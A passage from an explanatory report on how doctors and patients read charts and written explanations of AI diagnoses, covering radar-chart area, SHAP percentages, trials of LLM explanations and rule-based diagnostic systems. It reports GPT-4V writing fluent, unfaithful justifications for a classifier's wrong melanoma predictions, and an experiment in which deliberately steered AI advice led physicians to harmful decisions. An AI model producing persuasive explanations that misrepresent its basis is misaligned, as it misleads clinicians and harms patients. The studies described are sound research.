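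A radar chart of one diagnosis has a single outline and may be easier to read than one that compares two dates. Doctors may also do better than children. The children took the test at home, where parents could help, and always saw these charts after a set of simpler ones. The figure of 41% should therefore not be taken as an estimate for doctors, though none of this is a reason to prefer a radar chart.

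In this comparison, the clarity ratings put the best and worst charts in the right order. But children rated the simpler charts about equally clear with or without lines marking where a score became a concern, even though the lines reduced the odds of a correct answer by about a third. This happened because children often thought a score near a line was a little bad even if it had not crossed it. Colouring the background by severity worked much better and nearly tripled the odds that a child could say how the person was doing compared with others.

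Albers, Fraterman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 studies of health-score charts for adult patients and clinicians in *Visualization formats of patient-reported outcome measures in clinical practice*, and found that no format was best overall. In one study, patients read bar charts of their scores over time correctly 88% of the time, and line graphs 74%. In another, six of 12 patients with heart failure misread a bar chart, though they were new to such charts. When charts showed what share of patients had improved, stayed the same or got worse, both patients and clinicians read pie charts more accurately than bar charts.

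The direction of the scale can matter more than the type of chart. In one study in the review, 96% of patients read a line graph correctly when higher scores meant better health, but only 64% did when lower scores meant better health. A patient used to charts on which a longer bar means better health could misread a chart of disease probabilities, on which a longer bar means the disease is more likely.

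*Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information* (Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues, 2023) compared charts with plain text in two randomised trials. In one, 417 Australian adults read about children's recovery from ear infections. In the other, 433 read about adults' recovery from tennis elbow. Participants saw the numbers as text, a bar graph, a line graph or a pictograph (a set of small icons showing a proportion), then answered six questions.

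| Format | Ear infection: difference from text | Tennis elbow: difference from text |
|---|---|---|
| Bar graph | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Line graph | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| Pictograph | +0.40 | +0.38 |

People who read the text scored 3.7 out of 6 on average in both trials. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and health literacy, no chart did significantly better than the text by their threshold. The bar graph was still the most popular format in both trials, the first choice of about a third of participants. In the ear infection trial, only 14% chose the pictograph, although the people who used it had the highest average score.

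The invented patient's bar chart may therefore be no easier to understand than the sentence "tuberculosis 70%, viral infection 20%, asthma 10%". The trials tested information about recovery, so charts and sentences that present diagnoses would need their own comparison.

### Why the area of a radar chart misleads

A reader may judge a radar chart by the size of its shape, but the area depends on the order in which the designer places the spokes. For n equally spaced spokes, it is

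A = ½ sin(360°/n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁)

where r₁ to rₙ are the values on the spokes. Each product multiplies two neighbouring values, so placing large values side by side makes the shape bigger.

Reordering the spokes of a radar chart can make its shape more than three times as large, even though the values stay the same. Suppose a chart has six spokes, three with values of 0.9 and three with values of 0.1. The area is the sum of the products of adjacent values, multiplied by half the sine of 60°, or 0.433. If the three large values are together, the products add up to 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 1.82, and the area is about 0.79. If large and small values alternate, all six products are 0.09, so they add up to 0.54 and the area is about 0.23. Reordering a bar chart would not change the bars' lengths or their total.

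The area also exaggerates differences in size. Doubling every value makes the shape four times as large.

The invented patient's radar chart has only three spokes, all next to each other, so their order doesn't affect its area. The area is still a poor guide to the weights. Written as fractions, weights of 50, 30 and 20 give an area of 0.13, while 50, 50 and 0 would give 0.11. If night sweats alone had decided the diagnosis, the weights would be 100, 0 and 0, and the shape would be a line with no area. Limmen and colleagues did not test whether children judged the charts by area, so their results don't show how often readers make this mistake.

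### Differences between readers

People differ in graph literacy, the ability to understand information in graphs. Durand, Yen and colleagues (2020), in *Graph literacy matters*, surveyed 436 people enrolled in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They scored an average of 1.47 out of 4 on a short graph literacy test. They then saw the risk of cancer returning presented in three formats and answered three questions about each. They averaged 1.91 correct answers with a table, 1.85 with a bar graph and 1.80 with a pictograph.

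Even with the table, people got more than a third of the answers wrong, and the choice of format made little difference. The pictograph scored lowest in this survey but highest in the Australian trials. People also tended to prefer the formats they understood better. Preference can therefore match accuracy, but a developer has to measure accuracy to find out whether they match.

Medical students generally read graphs better than the public does. In *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students* (Soler Wenglein, Heidenreich and Friederichs, 2025), 449 students averaged 11.42 points on a 13-question test, compared with 9.4 for the German public. One question asked which of two treatments worked better, using graphs of how the percentage of sick patients fell under each. The graphs had no scale on the vertical axis, so the right answer was "can't say". Only 48% of the students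 chose it, including 38% of first-year students and 58% of fifth-year students.

The radar chart of symptom weights has a similar flaw. The weights have no unit, so they may not be comparable between patients. If night sweats have a weight of 50 for one patient and 30 for another, a doctor might conclude that they mattered more to the first diagnosis, but the charts don't establish this.

### Charts of what a model used

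Clinicians like bar charts of a model's reasons, but there is little evidence that they read them correctly. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction: a bar chart of SHAP values, a table of changes that would lower the predicted risk, and a short if-then rule.

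Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. Many praised its bars and colours, and ten said the explanation agreed with their own clinical judgement, which is evidence that it was plausible. But seven were somewhat confused by the chart, and one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Six people misread the rows of the table as successive measurements of one patient, when each row was a separate "what if" scenario.

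These misunderstandings occurred even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. Haas and colleagues report that a short clarification resolved the confusion about the SHAP chart's axes and units. But they did not ask questions with right and wrong answers, so the interviews didn't measure how well participants read the chart afterwards.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to rate explanations of a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. On a scale from −2 to 2, the clinicians rated their understanding at 0.88 for attribution scores, 0.67 for altered versions of the patient's data and 0.66 for if-then rules. Brown and colleagues warn that such self-reports may not match objective measures.

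Developers can also change the meaning of attribution scores when they simplify them for patients. Willson, Radityo and colleagues (2025), in *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results*, describe an Indonesian app that estimates a user's risk of diabetes and explains it with a bar chart or a pie chart. The app converts each factor's SHAP value, Sᵢ, into a percentage:

Pᵢ = |Sᵢ| / Σ|Sⱼ| × 100%

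The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. Suppose the starting risk is 30%, family history adds 20 percentage points, body weight adds 10, and the user's young age subtracts 10. The risk is then 50%. The sizes of the three effects add up to 40 percentage points, so family history takes up 50% of the pie chart, body weight 25% and age 25%.

A user could easily think that family history accounts for half of the risk, or that age contributes as much to the risk as body weight does. The app colours age green to show that it lowers the risk, but its slice still counts towards the 100%. The percentages also don't show how large the effects are. The pie chart would look the same if the three effects were 2, 1 and −1 points, but the risk would be only 32%.

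Willson and colleagues chose the two formats after users in surveys gave them higher comprehension scores than standard SHAP and LIME charts. They then evaluated the finished app with 12 people and reported a comprehension score of 4.31 out of 5. That score averages users' agreement with statements about matters such as clarity and simple language, so it doesn't measure how accurately they read the charts. Both charts scored 3.75 for clarity, compared with 4.50 for the text that GPT-4o writes to accompany them. Users with little schooling at first found both charts hard to understand and relied on the colours and the text. A participant trained in visual design recommended a chart with bars pointing in opposite directions, to separate the factors that raise the risk from those that lower it.

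### Causes, treatments and severity

A reader can mistake a factor's contribution to the model's output for a cause of the disease. In a chart explaining a tuberculosis diagnosis, a long bar for night sweats means that they influenced the model. A drug that stopped the sweating would remove that finding from the patient's description, but it would not cure the tuberculosis.

Some professionals in the German interviews drew treatment ideas from the explanations. One cardiologist would have used the SHAP chart when deciding on doses and investigating possible anaemia. The chart alone can't show that correcting anaemia would help, though investigating it may be good medicine. Another cardiologist saw this danger in the table, where higher haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, went with a lower predicted risk. This could prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, which the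 cardiologist said would be the wrong step.

Readers can also confuse probability with severity. The 70% bar for tuberculosis shows how likely the disease is, and would be the same length whether the case was mild or life-threatening. If a chart gives a chest strain 95% and a heart attack 5%, the heart attack may still need action first. Patients could be especially prone to this confusion if the same hospital website also shows them health scores, because those charts use similar bars to show how well a person is doing. A label such as "how likely, not how serious" might help, and a developer could test it by comparing readers' answers with and without it.

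### Charts of LLM diagnoses

There is very little direct evidence on how people read charts of an LLM's diagnoses. Kang and colleagues did not test how people read the charts on their platform, and Tabassum and Kaiser only collected ratings of their chatbot's display. The Indonesian app does not provide direct evidence because a conventional model estimates the risk and the LLM writes the text.

The studies of health scores give some idea of how well people can find and compare values, but they can't show how doctors or patients will interpret weights that an LLM wrote about its own answer. A test of the invented patient's radar chart would have to include a question about what the 50 for night sweats means. Before marking the answers, the developer would have to decide on a meaning and check that the number fits it.

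## How explanations change diagnoses and trust

A doctor can read a chart correctly and still make a worse decision because of it. Suppose the invented patient has lymphoma, but the system's diagnosis is tuberculosis. The doctor sees that night sweats have the longest spoke in the radar chart, accepts the diagnosis because night sweats are typical of tuberculosis, and doesn't order the scan that would have revealed the lymphoma. Following the system's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. She could also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct diagnosis because she finds the chart unconvincing. A chart can reduce one of these mistakes while increasing the other, so researchers have to measure both.

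### A trial of the tuberculosis display

A developer could measure the effect of the charts as follows.

1. Collect patient cases with confirmed diagnoses, including plenty in which the system's suggestion is wrong.
2. Randomly assign each doctor to one of four groups, which see no suggestion, the suggestion alone, the suggestion with the bar chart, or the suggestion with the radar chart.
3. Give every group the same cases and keep the suggestions identical, so that only the display differs.
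4. Report the doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, and count how often they adopted a wrong one.

Including a group of doctors who see only the LLM's suggestion lets a trial isolate the effect of the charts. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly unaided, 75% with the suggestion, and 75% with both the suggestion and a radar chart. The chart did not improve accuracy, but without the suggestion-only group, the trial would show only that the whole display produced a gain of 15 percentage points.

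Separate results for right and wrong suggestions matter because the average depends on how often the system is right:

average change = a × G − (1 − a) × L

Here a is the system's accuracy, G is the doctors' gain in accuracy when the suggestion is right, and L is their loss when it is wrong. If adding the radar chart brings a gain of 4 points and a loss of 20, doctors do 1.6 points better on average with a system that is right 90% of the time, but 0.8 points worse with one that is right 80% of the time.

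Wrong suggestions are usually a minority of cases, so results for them are less certain. If each group has 100 doctors and each doctor sees two wrong suggestions, the group makes only 200 decisions about them. Two equally good displays could then differ by about 10 percentage points by chance.

Some experiments, such as the one reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, include only correct advice. They can show whether explanations help doctors accept good advice, but they can't detect over-reliance on wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends comparing the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording how often clinicians override the system.

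### Why satisfaction scores are not enough

Surveying users is much cheaper than running a trial, but a survey can miss over-reliance. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians about several ways of explaining an AI system's diagnoses of medical images, and 88% agreed that it was important for the AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box drawn around the abnormal area together with a written report. But when the study included false diagnoses, half of the physicians trusted them.

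Doctors can also give similar ratings to explanations that affect their accuracy differently. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave radiologists three kinds of LLM advice. The radiologists rated all three about equally helpful, but their accuracy differed by almost 10 points between the best and worst kinds of advice.

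Different users also prefer different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study with clinical scenarios, says that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The patients' stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different finding would have changed the result. A developer could use such preferences to choose which formats to test on patients, but a patient could be just as satisfied with a false counterfactual. In the invented case, "without the night sweats, the system would not have suggested tuberculosis" sounds informative, but removing the night sweats would have left the probability of tuberculosis at 70%.

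Higher trust is a poor measure of an explanation's success, because trust helps only when the advice is right. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its predictions. Both effects would be harmful when the system was wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for cases where a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice.

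### When an LLM explains another model's prediction

In the largest experiment to separate right from wrong advice, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on skin conditions. The study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

The lay participants judged whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, half of them melanomas, along with an image classifier's prediction for each. The researchers chose the images so that everyone saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones. They randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The simplest showed the prediction and the classifier's confidence. The other three each added one item: a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the prediction, a set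 of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

The participants' accuracy changed as follows when they had the AI's help, in percentage points.

| Display | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
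| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM text brought the largest gain when the classifier was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department (Columbia DBMI), puts the gain at about 13% and the loss at about 21% in the published version, matching the preprint. The difference between the losses with and without the text was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035).

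Judging only by the last column would favour the LLM text. Compared with the prediction alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the classifier was wrong. If those effects held for a less accurate classifier, the text would improve average accuracy as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and missing a melanoma is usually far worse than mistaking a mole for one. Across all displays, the AI's help raised accuracy by 11 points on moles and by 6 points overall, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas.

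GPT-4V wrote reasons for the output of a separate classifier, so its text could not report how the classifier had reached that output. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation matched the mole to the textbook signs of melanoma, including a lack of symmetry. The researchers found that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader could see some irregularity in the photograph and take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

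The experiment is evidence that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. On average, people diagnosed more accurately when the prediction came with reasons unconnected to the classifier's computation than when they saw the prediction alone. In Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional example of random highlighting, users benefited because the convincing heat maps appeared only beside correct outputs. In this experiment, the written reasons made people follow both right and wrong predictions, and people benefited because the classifier was right five times out of six. The heat map, which software calculates from the classifier's own activity, changed each result by less than one point compared with the prediction alone.

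Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the classifier was right but the explanations were poor, LLM text raised lay people's accuracy by 12 points, while heat maps or similar images raised it by 9. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague remark about an irregular border fits many moles, so a lay person is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

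People who deferred to the AI had been less accurate to begin with, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others. The researchers counted people as deferential if they gave no correct answers on the images the AI got wrong. Part of the gap follows from that definition, because a less skilled person is more likely to get those images wrong even without the AI. Still, many of the people who most needed help were also ill-equipped to notice when the AI was wrong.

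### Were the physicians resilient?

The physicians in the same study had the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses for photographs of 34 possible skin conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With it, these figures rose by about 21 and 43 percentage points. The AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians checked the AI's advice against their own knowledge and resisted its mistakes.

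The accuracy figures are weak support for that conclusion, because the physicians' accuracy was already so low. If a doctor would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway, copying a wrong suggestion can't make her answer any less correct. The measure of deference has a similar problem. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of misdiagnosing both of two images. She would then probably count as deferential, although she had never followed the AI. A more informative result would be how often physicians typed in the AI's wrong diagnosis.

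The comparison with medical students is better evidence. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that training or experience helps people resist bad advice, but doesn't show how well the physicians did so.

Physicians may also have been too reluctant to follow good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, but even with its help their first diagnosis was right in only about a third. A doctor who copied every prediction would have done far better. The lay participants also scored below the classifier (75.8% versus 83.3%). A display that made physicians more sceptical could help them avoid the AI's mistakes but still leave them with fewer correct diagnoses.

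The LLM text helped physicians least, raising the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Chance could easily account for this difference, which had a 95% confidence interval in the preprint from 21 points worse to 4 points better, although Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. The text's one clear benefit was a stronger correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, at 0.49 compared with 0.08 without any AI. A doctor with a better sense of when she might be wrong is more likely to order another test or consult a specialist.

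### Whether the AI or the doctor should go first

Xu and colleagues also had half of the groups make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction, while the other half saw the prediction first. When the prediction came first, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points with the LLM text, the largest increase for any display. The researchers therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

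Their accuracy results do not settle which order is better. The groups that saw the AI's prediction first then reconsidered each case with it hidden, and by the second round neither order had a significant advantage for physicians or lay people. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and did little if they came later.

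Both results could occur because a doctor who has no diagnosis in mind is easier to influence, which helps when the suggestion is right and harms when it is wrong. For the invented patient, an early suggestion of lymphoma could lead the doctor to ask questions she would otherwise not have asked, while an early bar showing 70% for tuberculosis could stop her from asking them. Zewe describes a compromise in which the doctor gives a hypothesis first and the AI then suggests other conditions.

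### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

Spitzer and colleagues found more favourable results for LLM explanations. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and did not correct the mistakes in that advice.

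| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | 31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% | +2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy significantly over working alone. It also improved accuracy by 7.2 points over the diagnosis with little explanation, though the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

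Some of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 produced each format with a different prompt, and it diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step than when it gave little explanation. That case is 5% of the total, so it could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did best in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were right. But it had no significant benefit when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those who saw the ranked list. The researchers point out that this second check excludes the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

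Other adjustments also weakened the result. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the other two kinds of advice was no longer significant at the usual threshold. Adjusting for time spent and text length reduced the advantage over working alone to 4.6 points, which was still significant. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so a few unusually good ones could have affected the comparison.

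Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped because doctors could follow it and find its mistakes, but their data give this limited support. Radiologists accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses whether they saw the full reasoning or almost none, so the reasoning did not visibly help them catch errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94% if it contained mistakes. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, mistakes in it would probably have made them less willing to accept the diagnosis.

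These figures are also only an indirect measure of influence. The researchers counted a diagnosis as followed if the radiologist's answer matched GPT-4's, but radiologists working alone sometimes make the same mistake as an LLM. The set of cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats too, with four for step-by-step reasoning and seven for the ranked list. A fairer measure would subtract, for each case, the share of unaided radiologists who gave the same wrong answer.

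The result for ranked lists is the most relevant to the invented patient's bar chart, which is also a ranked list of diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. The radiologists still gave the first diagnosis in most of the seven. Spitzer and colleagues offer a second reason why lists might mislead. Research on how people judge diagrams of possible faults suggests that a longer list seems more complete, so people think less about what it leaves out. A doctor who sees bars for tuberculosis, viral infection and asthma might be less likely to think of lymphoma than one who sees only the word "tuberculosis". GPT-4's lists had short justifications instead of percentages, so a developer would have to test the bar chart separately.

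### Why the two experiments differ

LLM text was the least helpful display for the primary care physicians, while step-by-step reasoning was the most helpful advice for the radiologists. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because both are compatible with a small benefit, such as 2 points. Compared with the prediction alone, the effect of the text could plausibly lie between −21 and +4 points for the physicians and between 0.3 and 14 points for the radiologists.

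Differences in design could also have produced different effects. Xu and colleagues kept the prediction the same and changed only the display, so their comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. A developer deciding whether to add an explanation to an existing system needs this kind of comparison. Spitzer and colleagues compared whole prompts, which changed both the explanation and the diagnosis, as a hospital would need to do when choosing between two complete systems.

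GPT-4V also had to justify another model's prediction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone and that they used every explanation without selection. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 explained its own diagnoses to the radiologists, and writing out the steps may have improved those diagnoses. That doesn't make the written reasoning faithful, and the study assessed whether the explanations were correct, not whether they reflected GPT-4's computation.

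Finally, the radiologists were working in their own specialty and averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. If the text mentioned a mass in the liver, they could look for it on the scan. The primary care physicians averaged six years in practice, and their low scores suggest that they could not recognise many of the skin conditions, so they would have found it harder to check GPT-4V's description of a rash.

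An explanation can also help a reader who rejects its conclusion. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes lay people who interpreted radiology reports with help from an AI system. In some tasks, the readers' initial judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but readers switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The explanation may have drawn their attention to a relevant passage.

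### Other evidence from clinicians

Earlier experiments suggest that clinicians don't reliably catch an AI's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps gave little protection against the biased model, and the smaller drop in accuracy with them could be due to chance.

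Clinicians can also fail to notice that someone has deliberately corrupted an AI's advice. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 experiment in which 225 physicians received AI advice on written cases from neurological intensive care. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. An AI's ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot than advice designed to mislead, but these physicians did not show the resilience that Xu and colleagues describe.

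Image-based explanations have given mixed results. Kayser and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 healthcare practitioners on chest X-rays and found that written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI, though less so when they also saw heat maps. Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared highlighted regions of an X-ray with example images from earlier cases. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians diagnosed more accurately with the highlighted regions. They also spent less time considering the advice, which is risky when the advice is wrong.

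*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations helped specialists. Counting melanomas and moles equally, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Individual results varied: 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same dermatologists worked with both displays in separate phases, so practice could have contributed to the change. Randomly assigning dermatologists to separate groups would avoid this problem.

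Evidence on charts of attribution scores, which most resemble the radar chart, mainly concerns how clinicians think and feel. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the nurses and physicians also ranked the five findings that best indicated a high risk of the patient getting worse. They then saw the three kinds of explanation in random order and could revise their rankings after each. All three kinds influenced the rankings and increased the clinicians' stated trust in the model, and attribution scores had the most positive effects. Nearly half of the clinicians wanted to see several kinds together.

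The experiment could not show whether a revised ranking was better or worse than the original. The researchers had selected or adjusted all five cases so that the patients really did look high-risk, which left no false alarms for the clinicians to reject. Every clinician also saw an explanation in every case. Brown and colleagues' results therefore support using attribution charts to draw attention to particular findings, but do not establish whether clinicians make better decisions with them.

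### Does a chart persuade by its mere presence?

People might find a diagnosis more believable just because there is a chart beside it. The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from *Blinded with Science* (Tal and Wansink, 2016), in which people read a description of a drug, with or without a simple bar chart that repeated a number from the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who saw only the text. Tal and Wansink suggested that charts persuade people because they look scientific.

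The finding that adding a chart makes claims about a drug more persuasive has not held up well. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) report four replications in which text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding slightly, which suggests that readers in the original study may have believed in the drug more because the chart helped them see how well it worked.

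The skin experiment also gives little reason to think that graphics are especially persuasive. When the classifier was wrong, lay people were 0.7 points less accurate with the heat map than with the prediction alone, and 6.5 points less accurate with the written explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent story takes less effort to accept than a heat map, which the reader has to interpret. Radar and bar charts could have a different effect, because their labels and numbers are easier to turn into a story than coloured patches on a photograph.

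An explanation can affect trust even when it contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested a program that recommends meals. One group received real explanations, another received explanations with no information in them, and a third received none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The experiment had only 30 participants and measured self-reported trust, so it is weak evidence about what doctors would do with a diagnosis.

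A developer could test the radar chart for such an effect by showing another group of doctors the same chart with the weights swapped, for example 50 for the cough, 30 for night sweats and 20 for weight loss. If these doctors followed the tuberculosis suggestion as often as doctors with the original chart, and both groups followed it more often than doctors with no chart, the increase would have little to do with the particular weights. If the original chart led to better decisions than the swapped one, the weights would have made a difference. But this could be because the original weights agreed with the doctors' textbooks, so the developer would still have to remove findings from the note to learn whether the weights described the model.

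## Choosing what to show: rule-based displays, checkable evidence and legal requirements

If the radar chart fails a deletion test, redrawing it will not help. The designer can instead rebuild the system so that the displayed quantities determine the diagnosis. Otherwise, the designer can present medical evidence for the doctor to check, without claiming that the model used it, or show the diagnosis and its error rates with no explanation.

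### Letting the displayed quantities decide

A display is faithful by construction if the program calculates the diagnosis from the quantities it shows. An LLM can still do part of the work. For the invented patient, the system could run as follows.

1. The LLM reads the doctor's note and lists the findings, each with the words it came from.
2. The doctor confirms or corrects the list.
3. A separate program applies fixed rules to the list.
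4. The display shows which rules applied and which findings satisfied them.

The rules could be a points system, as in Tabassum and Kaiser's chatbot, or a logic program, which is a set of if-then statements. Two invented rules for suspecting tuberculosis might be:

```
Suspect(p, "tuberculosis") :- Has(p, "cough"), Has(p, "night sweats").
Suspect(p, "tuberculosis") :- Has(p, "cough"), Has(p, "weight loss").
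```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". The invented patient satisfies both rules. The doctor can work out from the display that the program would still suspect tuberculosis without the night sweats, because the second rule would apply. She can also see that it would not suspect tuberculosis without the cough. She could not work this out from three weights on a radar chart. But the rules give no probability, so a 70% bar would need another source.

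LLMs can also help to write the rules. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, had three LLMs translate the World Health Organization's criteria for four mood disorders into Datalog, a logic programming language. The researchers then corrected the best program, which came from GPT-4o. They tested the programs on 30 hypothetical patients and asked the LLMs to diagnose the same patients directly.

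| LLM | Correct when the LLM diagnosed directly | Correct with the LLM's own rules | Correct with corrected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30, and 4 partly correct | – |
| Llama 3.2 | 19 of 30 | 9 of 30 | – |

The "right" diagnoses came from the researchers' own logic program, which they had checked against the manual. The perfect score therefore shows that the corrected rules match the researchers' reading of the manual, but not how well the rules would diagnose real patients.

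The mistakes in the uncorrected rules are more informative. The criteria mention a "history of" mood episodes, and GPT-4o interpreted this so literally that its final rules ignored current symptoms. The rules therefore gave no diagnosis for a patient with bipolar type I disorder who was having a mixed episode, with manic and depressive symptoms together, but had no earlier episodes on record. Llama's rules compared a count of symptoms with an arbitrary threshold, and diagnosed bipolar type I in 25 of the 30 patients when only nine had it. In all these cases, a display of the rules would have been completely faithful to the program, even though the rules themselves were faulty.

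GPT-4o's program ran without an error message, so finding its faults required someone who knew the criteria. To correct it, the researchers added 57 lines and removed ten, so they wrote more than a third of the final 154 lines. These LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones may write better rules, but a hospital would still need an expert to check them.

Gemou and Lamprou (2025), in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, describe a similar system, McCoy, which uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming. An LLM turns medical literature into rules, and a solver searches for conclusions consistent with all of them. On a public collection of symptom lists, McCoy correctly diagnosed 95% of chickenpox cases and all cases of pneumonia and the common cold. Gemou and Lamprou don't report how many cases they used.

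McCoy prints a trace of its reasoning. In the published example, the program diagnosed chickenpox partly because of a high fever. The trace shows that it had inferred the high fever from a mild fever, and the mild fever from a loss of appetite. A bar labelled "high fever" would have hidden these inferences. A doctor who reads the trace can reject them and take the patient's temperature.

McCoy also has to return at least one diagnosis. If the recorded symptoms aren't enough, the solver can assume others, but as few as possible. A patient whose disease is missing from the rules could therefore get a diagnosis that depends on symptoms nobody observed. A display for such a system should mark which symptoms the doctor recorded, which the program inferred and which it assumed.

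Both prototypes started from symptoms that were already in a standard form, so neither was a test of whether an LLM can extract findings from a note. If an LLM reads each finding correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read ten findings without an error only about 60% of the time. Showing the source words helps the doctor notice that "weight loss" came from "no weight loss", but it won't reveal a finding that the LLM missed.

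A commercial product, UpDoc, already divides the work in this way, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. The article describes UpDoc, which the US regulator cleared in December 2025, as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol.

### Diagrams as competing hypotheses

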